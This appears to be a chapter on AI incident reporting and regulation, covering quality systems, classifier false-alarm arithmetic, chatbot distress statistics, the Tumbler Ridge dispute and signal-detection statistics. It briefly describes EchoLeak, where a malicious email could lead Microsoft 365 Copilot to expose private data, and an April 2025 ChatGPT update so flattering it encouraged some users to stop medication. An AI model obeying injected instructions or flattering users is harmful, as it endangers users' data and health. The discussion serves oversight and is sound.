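Every reporting duty described so far leaves the first decision to the company. Its staff learn of an event, compare it with the legal definition, and either file a report or close the case. Device makers must do this within a *quality system*, the documented procedures a company uses to handle complaints and to investigate and correct faults. The EU will require a similar system for high-risk AI. The task is harder for chatbot companies, because they have to look for harm in far more conversations than their staff could read.

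### One complaint, step by step

On February 2, 2026, the FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) replaced the American quality-system rules for device makers, which dated from 1996, according to Chen (2026), a consultant. The new rule incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard to which most device makers were already certified. The FDA added some requirements of its own, so certification alone does not prove compliance. NSF's *FDA QMSR What Changed and Why It Matters* explains that several of these additions concern records, including how a company evaluated each complaint. Even companies whose devices are exempt from most of the rule must keep complaint files, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* page.

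Suppose the radiologist who found the missed tumour mentions it to the software company's sales representative over the phone. Under ISO 13485, a complaint is any written, electronic or spoken allegation that a device on the market is deficient, so the representative has to pass it on. The company must also search its service records for complaints. If a technician writes after a routine visit that the software "missed one last month", that note may be a complaint, even if nobody at the hospital meant to make one. BD's late reports came from records of this kind.

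The company then opens a file for the complaint. The FDA's rule requires the file to identify the device and the person who complained, and to record the date and details of the complaint, any correction and any reply. For software, the version is especially important because the company may have released several updates since the scan.

Next, someone decides whether the company must tell the FDA. The time limit for reporting is already running, so this decision often comes before anyone knows the cause. If not, the staff record their reasons in the file and still handle the complaint, so even an unreported near miss can lead to a repair.

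The investigators reproduce the error on the same version of the software and trace it to one make of scanner, but they still have to explain why it occurs. The software may have learned from very few images made by that scanner, and the company may have missed the gap in testing because the test images came from the same hospitals as the training images. In that case, the *root cause* is the way the company chooses its test images. If the engineers retrain the software but keep the same tests, the next version could have the same weakness with another scanner.

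ISO 13485 distinguishes three kinds of response to faults. A *correction* deals with the fault itself, for example by warning hospitals and rechecking old scans. A *corrective action* removes the cause, for example by requiring test images from every make of scanner that customers use. A *preventive action* addresses a fault that has not occurred yet, such as the same gap in the company's mammogram software.

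Finally, the company must check that the fix worked and did not make the device less safe. Testing the software on new scans with known diagnoses would show more than rerunning the missed scan, which the engineers may have used for retraining. The new scans should come from both the affected scanner and others, because retraining can improve results on one machine and worsen them on another.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

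Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a written quality system. It must cover, among other things, testing, data management, risk management, record-keeping, the reporting of serious incidents, and the responsibilities of managers and staff. Small firms may keep theirs simpler, and device makers may add these elements to their existing system.

The article is less specific than ISO 13485 about complaints. It mentions communication with customers but does not require a complaint file or a written reason for not investigating a complaint. Article 20 requires corrective action if a system breaks the Act's rules but does not specify a check that the action worked. A provider could therefore comply with both articles using a much less thorough procedure than a device maker's.

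Article 72 of the Act goes further by requiring *post-market monitoring*, in which the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's lifetime. This helps with faults that appear only as a pattern across many cases. A provider of hiring software that compared results across employers might discover that the software rejects too many older applicants, even if none of them complained. But some of the necessary data, such as hospitals' later diagnoses, belong to deployers, and Article 72 gives the provider no clear right to them.

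High-risk systems must also record events automatically. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. In the hospital example, eight months passed between the missed tumour and its discovery. If the company had kept its logs for only six months, the hospital would still have the scan, but the company might be unable to confirm which version of the software had read it. Six months is probably too short to suit the purpose of software that looks for slow-growing disease.

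Like the duty to report serious incidents, these requirements will have little practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

### Records for investigating an agent

When software misses a tumour on a scan, investigators mainly need the scan, the result and the software version. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps and use several other programs, so its developer has to keep many more records. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start from the possible causes of an incident and work out which records are necessary.

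One classification sorts the causes of events into three groups. *System factors* come from training and design. *Contextual factors* come from the task, the tools and the information available to the AI agent. *Cognitive errors* are the agent's visible failures to notice, interpret, decide or act correctly. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

Three factors could combine to make an AI agent pay a supplier's invoice twice. The bank's website is slow (a contextual factor), the software connecting the agent to the website discards the late confirmation (a system factor), and the agent interprets the missing confirmation as a failed payment and pays again (a cognitive error). A log of the AI model's inputs and outputs would show only the cognitive error, so the company might retrain the model when it should have repaired the connecting software.

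Ezell and colleagues recommend three kinds of records. Some belong in the incident report, while the developer or deployer should keep the more sensitive ones for investigators who ask.

| Records | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant extracts, without personal information | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including written reasoning, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
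| System documentation | Exact version, public documentation and basic settings | Training and testing details, changes between versions, and secure access for re-running the event |
| Tools | What each tool is, its version and what it lets the agent do | What the agent did or tried to do with it, how it got access, what the tool returned and any errors |

The "short and plain statement" that California requires can leave out almost all of this. Without such records, outsiders can learn that an incident happened but not why. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let a malicious email expose a user's private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The public notices don't give enough detail to show whether the assistant failed to recognise that the email's instructions were untrusted or recognised this and complied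 anyway, and the two failures would need different fixes.

The model's written reasoning can help settle such questions, but it is not always a faithful account of how the model chose its action. Investigators should compare it with what the agent did.

Keeping everything would be expensive and intrusive. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. They recommend a similar arrangement, with longer storage for riskier uses such as financial decisions. A short default works only if someone notices the problem before the data is deleted. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false police tip, though the tip occurred in the company's own testing, where customers' retention periods need not apply. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, which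 may make a full investigation impossible.

### Why chatbots strain this method

An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system under the AI Act, so Articles 17 and 72 do not apply to it. Its developer could voluntarily copy the device makers' procedure, but several steps would not work.

The procedure only works if staff can recognise a fault. Software that reads medical scans has one task, and a later diagnosis shows whether it was right. But a chatbot has no specification for most of what people ask it. If a lonely man talks to one every evening for six months and gradually stops seeing his friends, staff may not find a single reply that anyone would call a malfunction. The problem is also difficult to reproduce, because the same prompt can produce a different reply and the developer may have updated the model since.

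The procedure also depends on somebody complaining. A chatbot company has a record of the conversation but seldom learns what the user did afterwards. Someone who trusts the chatbot's bad advice has no reason to complain about it. If a user dies by suicide, the family may not know the conversations exist.

Companies therefore look for signs of danger themselves, using *classifiers*, programs that sort conversations into categories such as self-harm or violence. A classifier's alarm is much weaker evidence than a complaint like that of the radiologist, who called because she had found a tumour. The alarm shows only that a user's words resemble those of people in danger, and a crime novelist or a worried parent may use the same words.

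### More than a thousand false alarms for each real case

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and seriously harms one in a million of them each week. A detector catches 90 percent of these cases and raises a false alarm on only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It seems excellent, but almost all of its alarms are false:

| | Harmed users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1,200 | about 1.2 billion |
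| Alarm | 1,080 | about 1,200,000 |
| No alarm | 120 | about 1,198,800,000 |

The share of alarms that are real is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of users harmed, *s* the share of real cases the detector catches, and *f* the share of other users it wrongly flags. With *p* = 0.000001, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.001, about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If each alarm took five minutes to review, the company would need about 2,500 reviewers working 40 hours a week.

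The company could make the detector stricter, which would reduce false alarms but miss more real cases. A second check helps more. If it kept 90 percent of the real cases and only 1 percent of the false alarms, reviewers would receive about 13,000 cases a week, which a few dozen people could handle. Of those cases, 972, or about one in 13, would be real. But the calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and both may well wrongly flag the same passage of fiction.

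It would also be hard to verify that the detector catches 90 percent of cases. The 120 missed cases are spread among 1.2 billion users who triggered no alarm, so reviewers would have to read the conversations of about ten million randomly chosen users to expect to find one. A company can measure its false alarms fairly easily, but it usually learns of its misses from a lawsuit or the news.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that content it should have blocked had got through, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was. In a later post, the company explained that it must tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

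### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

That later post, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025), estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15%, explicit signs of possible planning or intent | 0.05%, explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent |
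| Psychosis or mania | 0.07%, possible signs of an emergency | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15%, possible signs of heightened attachment | 0.03% |

In a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users, these small shares would mean that 1.8 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 840,000 show signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, and outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions. It then estimated how often such conversations occurred in real use. The post does not give the sample size or the detector's error rates, so outsiders cannot calculate the margin of error, which could be large for conditions this rare. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of users, those errors would make up a third of the suicide estimate. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change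 the figures significantly, that the categories overlap, and that later estimates may not be comparable.

The estimates also measure distress rather than harm from ChatGPT. Many of these users would have been in distress anyway, and some may have received good advice. To count adverse events, a company would have to identify the people ChatGPT made worse, which requires knowing what happened to them.

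False alarms are a smaller problem at a rate of 0.15 percent, the rate for signs of suicidal planning. If the detector in the invented example looked for those signs, about 57 percent of its alarms would be correct. But the company would have over a million genuine alarms a week and no good way to predict which of those users will come to harm, so sending a regulator a separate report about each would be pointless.

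The post also includes something like a device maker's check that a fix worked. OpenAI estimated that responses about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards became 65 percent less common in real use after an update. Clinicians compared 630 responses on difficult cases and found 52 percent fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. These results are reasonable evidence that the responses improved, but the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, and OpenAI did not measure whether fewer users came to harm.

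### Reporting totals instead of cases

California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires annual reports rather than reports of individual events. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service. An operator must have a procedure for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including by referring users at risk to a crisis service. From July 1, 2027, it must also give the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report with the number of times it referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and a description of its procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The report contains no personal information, and the office publishes the data.

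This suits chatbots in some ways, because nobody has to decide whether the chatbot caused a particular death and no official reads private conversations. But the total number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Two companies with the same number of users in the same state of mind could report very different totals. If one displays a crisis line whenever someone mentions feeling hopeless, it might report five million referrals. If the other waits for an explicit threat, it might report 50,000. The second company would look safer, though it may be more dangerous.

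The report also omits the number of users, so a doubling of referrals could mean twice as many users, more distress among them, or a more sensitive detector. The law could solve much of this problem by requiring the number of users, the date of any change to the detector, and the results of a yearly test on a standard set of conversations. With those figures, officials could at least compare one company's results from year to year.

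The law does let injured users sue for damages, so some individual cases will come to light in court, though years after the event.

### The Tumbler Ridge dispute

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and then shot herself. She wounded 27 others, according to VOCM. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after flagging it for concerning behaviour, but did not tell the police (CityNews Toronto's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)). The company said this was because it had not identified credible or imminent planning, paNOW reported.

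Later that month OpenAI said it would have alerted the police under its revised policy (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages*, 2026). In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. British Columbia sued the company in California in September. The province says "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). It has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

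The argument for a legal duty to report is that OpenAI had only its own policy to follow. The Tyee (2026), a Canadian news site, argued that closing the account dealt with the company's liability but did nothing about the person using it. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants one national threshold for reporting threats, according to CKOM.

Opponents doubt that companies can judge who is dangerous. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that even health professionals find this difficult, although they know a patient's history and may know whether the patient has access to weapons. An AI company usually has only the conversation, and a legal duty to report would encourage it to do so whenever in doubt. In Tumbler Ridge, the police already knew about the shooter's mental health crises and the guns in her home, so it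 is uncertain whether a call from OpenAI would have prompted them to act.

Privacy is the other main objection. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy warns that mandatory reporting would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a large scale, and would apply only when harm was already imminent. It prefers duties to design safer products. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate*, Geist (2026) opposes using an online harms law to police private chats. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, favours a narrow duty to report serious threats, but has noted that a legal threshold might closely resemble the one OpenAI already used.

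The false-alarm calculation supports the opponents if a reporting duty covers every suspicion. It is less relevant to Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff had already flagged the conversations and considered whether to call the police. Whether police could look into every such case depends on how many accounts reach that stage. They could if OpenAI closes a few hundred accounts a year for credible signs of violence, but not if it closes hundreds of thousands.

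OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. These would be much more useful if OpenAI included how many accounts its staff reviewed, how many it closed for violence, and how many referrals the police found justified.

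The same figures would help to test the revised policy. The test would apply the new rule to all the accounts OpenAI closed in 2025 and count how many more people the company would have referred. This would be a better check than whether the rule catches the shooter, since a rule written after the shooting was almost bound to do that.

### Canada's proposed rule

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. As introduced, the bill would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, and then direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available (the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026)). It would not require chatbot companies to call the police, an omission that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, criticised the day after the bill was introduced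 (Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

A company can accept many more false alarms when it shows users a crisis message than when it refers them to the police. A novelist who sees an unnecessary message loses a few seconds, but a visit from armed officers may put them in danger. The message probably also does less than a referral to stop someone who is determined to kill.

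Canada's Bill C-34 would require social media companies to give a new Digital Safety Commission their criteria, "if any", for notifying police and the number of times they did so. The Government of Canada (2026) says that chatbot companies must also be open about their thresholds for reporting users in a crisis. The law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this approach as requiring companies to disclose policies and statistics instead of requiring them to report incidents. Penalties could reach 10 million Canadian dollars or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

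C-34 would also require chatbot companies to adopt the first step of a device maker's quality system. They would need a simple way for users to flag harmful replies or a failure to respond to a crisis, and a named contact to receive users' concerns. The bill's chatbot duties don't include the next step, in which the company decides whether a complaint is serious enough to report and records its reasons.

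The bill was still in committee on December 5, 2026, and the committee will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). In June, DLA Piper expected the new rules to take several years to come into force.

### The incentive to decide that an event is not reportable

A company that reports an event will have to pay for staff time, legal fees and possibly lawsuits, while a company that stays silent may never be fined. Suppose a report would cost $200,000 and the fine for failing to report is $1 million, the maximum in California. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the expected fine is $100,000, so staying silent is cheaper on average. Reporting becomes cheaper only if the chance of discovery exceeds 20 percent, and that chance is low for events recorded only in the company's own logs.

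Few companies would make this calculation openly, and most borderline events can go unreported without bad faith. The definitions contain words such as "significant", "foreseeable" and "materially", and the people who interpret them usually work for the company that a report would hurt. Over hundreds of decisions, even a slight preference for interpretations that avoid a report would keep many events out of the record.

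If a company risks punishment only for staying silent, it has the opposite incentive, to report too much. CIGI raises this concern about police referrals, where much of the harm from a mistaken report falls on the user. Reports to a safety regulator carry less of this risk because they need not identify the user. It is therefore reasonable to set a low threshold for telling a regulator about an event and a high one for telling the police about a person. Public debate about Tumbler Ridge has focused on the police, but a confidential report to a regulator in June 2025, without the user's name, could have allowed the regulator to scrutinize OpenAI's threshold eight months before the shooting.

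Device regulation limits the incentive to underreport by requiring a written reason for each decision not to report. The reporting sections of California's and New York's frontier AI laws require no such record. Requiring one would add little work, since a company has to think through the decision anyway. A company could strengthen the safeguard by giving the decision to someone outside the product team and having a second person recheck a random sample of closed cases.

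Written reasons for reporting decisions restrain a company only if someone outside it can demand to see them. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February 2026 for its policies and its records of the shooter's conversations, and in September ordered the company to produce them. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order.

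## How a regulator finds patterns in the reports

Regulators receive thousands or millions of reports, and few of them prove much alone. Officials look for a *signal*, a pattern in the reports that suggests a new or growing risk and justifies investigation. Medicines regulators have the most practice at this. Staff at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) work from statistical summaries of the reports on each combination of drug and event, according to the agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*.

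An agency rarely knows how many people used a product, so it cannot calculate how often the product causes harm. Instead, it compares reports with other reports.

### The two ratios

*Disproportionality analysis* tests whether an event makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of all other products' reports. Suppose 30 of a regulator's 1,000 reports on one scan-reading program (3%) describe poor results on images from one make of scanner, compared with 200 of its 100,000 reports on all other programs (0.2%).

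| | Reports of the event | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This product | *a* = 30 | *b* = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other products | *c* = 200 | *d* = 99,800 | 100,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* divides one share by the other:

[*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 0.03 / 0.002 = 15

The *reporting odds ratio* uses odds instead of shares:

(*a* / *b*) / (*c* / *d*) = *ad* / *bc* = (30 × 99,800) / (970 × 200) ≈ 15.4

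The two results are close because the event is uncommon in both rows.

Chance can also produce a high ratio, so analysts calculate a confidence interval. The standard error of the odds ratio's natural logarithm is √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*), or about 0.2 here, which gives a 95 percent interval from 10.5 to 22.8. Thresholds for a signal vary. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of a cancer treatment, requires at least three reports and an interval entirely above 1. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* also requires a ratio of at least 3.

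A ratio of 15 does not mean that the program fails 15 times as often as its rivals. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* explains that these measures cannot estimate risk or establish a cause. The ratio may be high because the hospitals that bought this program own more scanners of that make. The method can also miss a product that has more of every kind of failure. If a program had ten times its rivals' rate of each kind, each would still make up the usual share of its reports, and every ratio would be 1.

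### Shrinking the small numbers

If another program has only five reports and one of them mentions the scanner, its proportional reporting ratio is 100. That is far higher than the first program's ratio, but it is based on a single complaint.

*Bayesian shrinkage* corrects for this by pulling ratios towards 1, most strongly when there are few reports. A simple version adds one half to both the observed number of reports and the number expected from other products' reports. The first program had 30 reports where 2 were expected, so its ratio falls only from 15 to 30.5 / 2.5, or about 12. The second had one report where 0.01 was expected, so its ratio falls from 100 to 1.5 / 0.51, or about 3.

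Analysts often express the result as an *information component*, the base-2 logarithm of the observed number divided by the expected number. Zero means no excess, and each additional point means the ratio has doubled. A common rule flags a product only if the lower end of the 95 percent interval is above zero, which a single complaint would not achieve. The rule may therefore miss a real danger until more reports arrive. One doctor's letter revealed thalidomide's effects, and a screen of this kind might have missed it.

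### Which users are at risk

Reports can also show that a product harms one group more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that an agency can rerun each time a report arrives. It flags any group whose share of the reports exceeds its share of the users by a chosen factor. Testing many groups repeatedly would normally produce false alarms, so the test requires stronger evidence before it flags a group.

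Researchers ran a test on past American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, as if the reports were just coming in. The test looked for any of 29 age and sex groups with more than twice its expected share of reports. Three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34, 61 and 69 reports, on dates between February 22 and March 28, 2021, before studies confirmed that young men were the most affected group. The researchers had the advantage of hindsight, since they already knew to look at myocarditis.

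The test requires knowing the makeup of the user population but not its size. For COVID-19 vaccines, researchers got this information from government vaccination records, although they had to estimate the shares of some groups by combining separate figures for age and sex. For a chatbot, the company may be the only one that knows what share of users are teenagers.

### How reporting habits distort the ratio

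Common reporting faults affect the ratio in different ways. In each row below, the event still makes up 0.2 percent of other products' reports.

| Change to the example | Reports of the event | All reports on the product | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1,000 | 15 |
| People report only a tenth as many events, for every product | 3 | 100 | 15 |
| The 30 reports describe ten events, each reported three times, and the agency removes the duplicates | 10 | 980 | 5 |
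| A news story prompts 60 more reports of the event | 90 | 1,060 | 42 |
| The company files 14,000 extra reports of trivial faults | 30 | 15,000 | 1 |

The surveys of health professionals suggest that under-reporting is common for medical devices. If it affects all products and events equally, it cancels out of the ratio, though it leaves the regulator with fewer reports. It is a bigger problem when it is uneven, for instance because one company has an obvious complaints button and another hides its form.

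Analysts can sometimes limit the effect of uneven reporting. Dai and colleagues show that if a group has at least β times its expected share of reports, and its reports per harm are at most *b* times the average, its true risk is at least β/*b* times the average. A group with 1.75 times its expected share that over-reports by no more than 25 percent therefore has at least 1.4 times the average risk. But analysts cannot determine *b* from the reports, so the conclusion is only as reliable as their guess of its value.

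Publicity is harder to correct for, because it is often about the same product and event the regulator is investigating. Surgeons who read Reuters's story about the TruDi navigation system may report problems they would otherwise have ignored. The dates of the events offer a partial check. If most reports in a burst are about operations from years earlier, publicity is a more likely explanation than a new fault.

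Over-reporting can hide a signal completely, as the last row of the table shows. The usual example is banking. American banks must send the Treasury Department a *suspicious-activity report* when they suspect that a transaction involves crime. A bank risks a large penalty if it fails to file a report, and the law protects it from customers' lawsuits over the reports it does file. Banks therefore have good reason to file whenever they are in doubt, and financial firms now file several million reports a year. Investigators can search the reports for a name they already have, but the serious cases do not stand out.

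An AI law that combined heavy fines for failing to report with full protection for anything a company reported would create the same incentive to over-report. A developer could even hide an embarrassing pattern among thousands of truthful reports of trivial events. Requiring a severity rating in each report would help, because analysts could then calculate the ratio for serious events alone.

### Two collections built from the news

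No regulator yet has a large collection of reports on chatbots, hiring tools or AI agents. The nearest equivalent is the FDA's collection of reports on AI devices, which often lack basic facts. Researchers who study AI incidents more broadly rely on two public collections, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each works.

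| | AI Incident Database | OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Incidents that led to harm, and hazards that plausibly could |
| Source | Submissions from contributors, mainly news articles | Articles from a news-tracking service |
| Who sorts them | Human editors | Language models |
| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
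| A weakness | 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions | Articles on one event that appear more than four days apart may count as separate events |

An incident has to pass six filters to enter either collection. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and record the incident. The record must then reach someone willing to report it, the database must pick up that report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If half of the incidents reaching each filter passed it, fewer than 2 percent would pass all six. The filters would probably admit a fatal robotaxi crash in California but exclude a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

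The counts therefore depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The estimated number of harms rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries about broad patterns. One was based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, which is not a count of harms. In the OECD monitor, 77 entries matched for 2025, but three cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

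### Press counts and mandatory crash reports

California allows a rare comparison of press coverage with a fuller record, because companies that test automated vehicles there must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these collision reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on automated vehicles from January 2019 to February 2025. In any one month, the database recorded at most four incidents, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions.

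The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match. Allowing for delays in press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199. The researchers also used each series separately to sort every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two classifications matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance.

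The comparison is a little unfair to the database, because its entries include incidents outside California and some involving Teslas that a human driver was supposed to supervise, while the state's figures include scrapes too minor for newspapers to cover. Even so, using the press count to judge whether crashes were becoming more common in California would have been little better than guessing.

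The text of the entries was more useful than their number. The researchers could tell from it when Waymo began operating in California, when Cruise expanded there and when Cruise withdrew. They already knew this history, so it is unclear whether experts could do as well with an unfamiliar technology.

### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to use such imperfect data without treating a rising count as proof of rising danger. The analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total *exposure*, meaning the opportunities for harm, in two successive periods. Dividing harm by exposure in each period and comparing the results shows whether each use is becoming more dangerous.

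| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect those still at risk |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating: keep watching | Receding: continue the current approach |

The analyst takes estimates from an authoritative source if one exists, combines partial sources if not, and otherwise relies on experts. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst does not classify the trend. Otherwise, the analyst gives each estimate a margin of uncertainty, and a computer repeatedly draws random values within those margins and counts how often each category results. A draw counts as unclassifiable if either trend is almost flat.

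The paper's two clearest cases compare 2024 with 2025 in the United States:

| | Chatbots and self-harm | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 4 million, then 12 million conversations in which users sought support | 57 million, then 187 million miles |
| Harm | 2.4 million, then 4 million conversations with a harmful response | 537, then 1,021 reported crashes |
| Harm per exposure | 60%, then 33% | 9.4, then 5.4 per million miles |
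| Mitigating | 59% | 91% |
| Unclassifiable | 32% | 7% |
| Escalating | 10% | 2% |

The chatbot result is weaker than it looks because it relies on OpenAI's own tests. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying their exposure estimate by the share of undesirable responses in those tests. They put that share at 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent after that, and applied it to every company's chatbots. Dividing harm by exposure just returns those percentages, so the finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is OpenAI's, extended to its competitors without evidence about them. OpenAI also tested its models on deliberately difficult conversations, so the totals in the millions are probably too high.

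The vehicle result is more convincing because the crash count comes from mandatory reports to NHTSA, though one crash can appear in them more than once. The 2025 mileage is extrapolated from Waymo's announcements, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry. Using either estimate alone would put the 2025 rate between about 4.4 and 7.5 crashes per million miles, still below the 2024 rate. NHTSA loosened its reporting thresholds in June 2025, which may explain part of the apparent improvement.

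The method fails for deliberate harm. The researchers could not classify deepfake scams or AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, because attackers do not announce their attempts and most failed attempts go unreported. Admitting this limit is better than inferring a trend from headlines, and it shows a regulator where new data would be most useful.

### Grouping reports of the same event

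Duplicates are a practical obstacle for any AI reporting system, since one striking failure can generate dozens of reports. Editors of the AI Incident Database match each new report to an existing incident by hand. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested software that does part of this work. It converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks every known incident for an editor by how close it is to the new report.

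The researchers trained and tested it on 3,805 reports of 815 incidents. The correct incident was among the top three suggestions for 98.2 percent of the test reports, compared with 58.4 percent for a standard keyword search. With headlines alone, the figure fell to 77.2 percent. A reporting form should therefore ask for a full description, even if it also has checkboxes.

But every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the experiment did not measure whether the software can recognise a new incident, which matters most for early warning. Reports with similar wording may also describe either one crash, which should count once, or two crashes of the same kind, which should count twice and are what a regulator hopes to notice. A date, a place and a case number would distinguish these cases more reliably than the text.

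### What AI reports would need

A drug keeps the same name and ingredients for years, but an AI model may appear under different names in many products, and a product may keep its name while the model inside it changes. If 30 reports about one model were spread evenly over 15 product names, each name would have only two, below the usual minimum of three. Combining the reports for all versions, however, can hide a fault that one update introduced. Reports therefore need to name the product, the model and the version of each.

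Reports that name both the product and the model could also reveal faults that arise only when a particular model is used in a particular product. Drug researchers already look for side effects that occur when patients take two medicines together, and *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* describes methods for doing this. Analysts could adapt these methods to detect a model that behaves well in one app and badly in another.

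Existing forms collect different details. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared three templates in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The European Commission's collects a product's registration number and software version, CSET's collects technical documentation, and the OECD's collects mainly details of how and where people used the system. Sidhu and colleagues also found no common set of incident categories and no agreement on whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or several. If one company files a case under "self-harm" and another files a similar one under "inappropriate content", the ratio will reflect how the companies categorize cases.

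The choice of products to compare matters just as much. Compared with robotaxis and software that reads medical scans, chatbots would look alarming on almost any measure of emotional harm. Drug researchers often compare similar products, as *Comparative analysis of adverse drug reaction reports for leukotriene receptor antagonists* does with three allergy and asthma medicines. But a few companies dominate the chatbot market. If most reports concerned ChatGPT, the baseline for other chatbots would largely reflect its faults. Comparing each version of a chatbot with the previous one may work better.

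These methods also need many reports. California and New York define critical safety incidents so narrowly that officials could read every report themselves. Statistics would be more useful for the everyday harms of chatbots and hiring tools, but users would need a way to report them. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose pooling users' reports about one named system and deciding beforehand what pattern will trigger action. They knew of no such public scheme for AI in mainstream use.

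The main example is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT so agreeable that it encouraged some users to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later, after complaints spread on social media. The complaints spread because the fault affected many people and made for entertaining posts. Complaints about a fault that harmed only a few users, or embarrassed them, might never have spread.

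A regulator that collects complaints also needs to analyse them together to find patterns. The US consumer finance regulator forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. According to the paper, no enforcement or legislation is known to have followed from patterns in the database. US vaccine officials, by contrast, continually check whether any side effect is unusually common among their reports.

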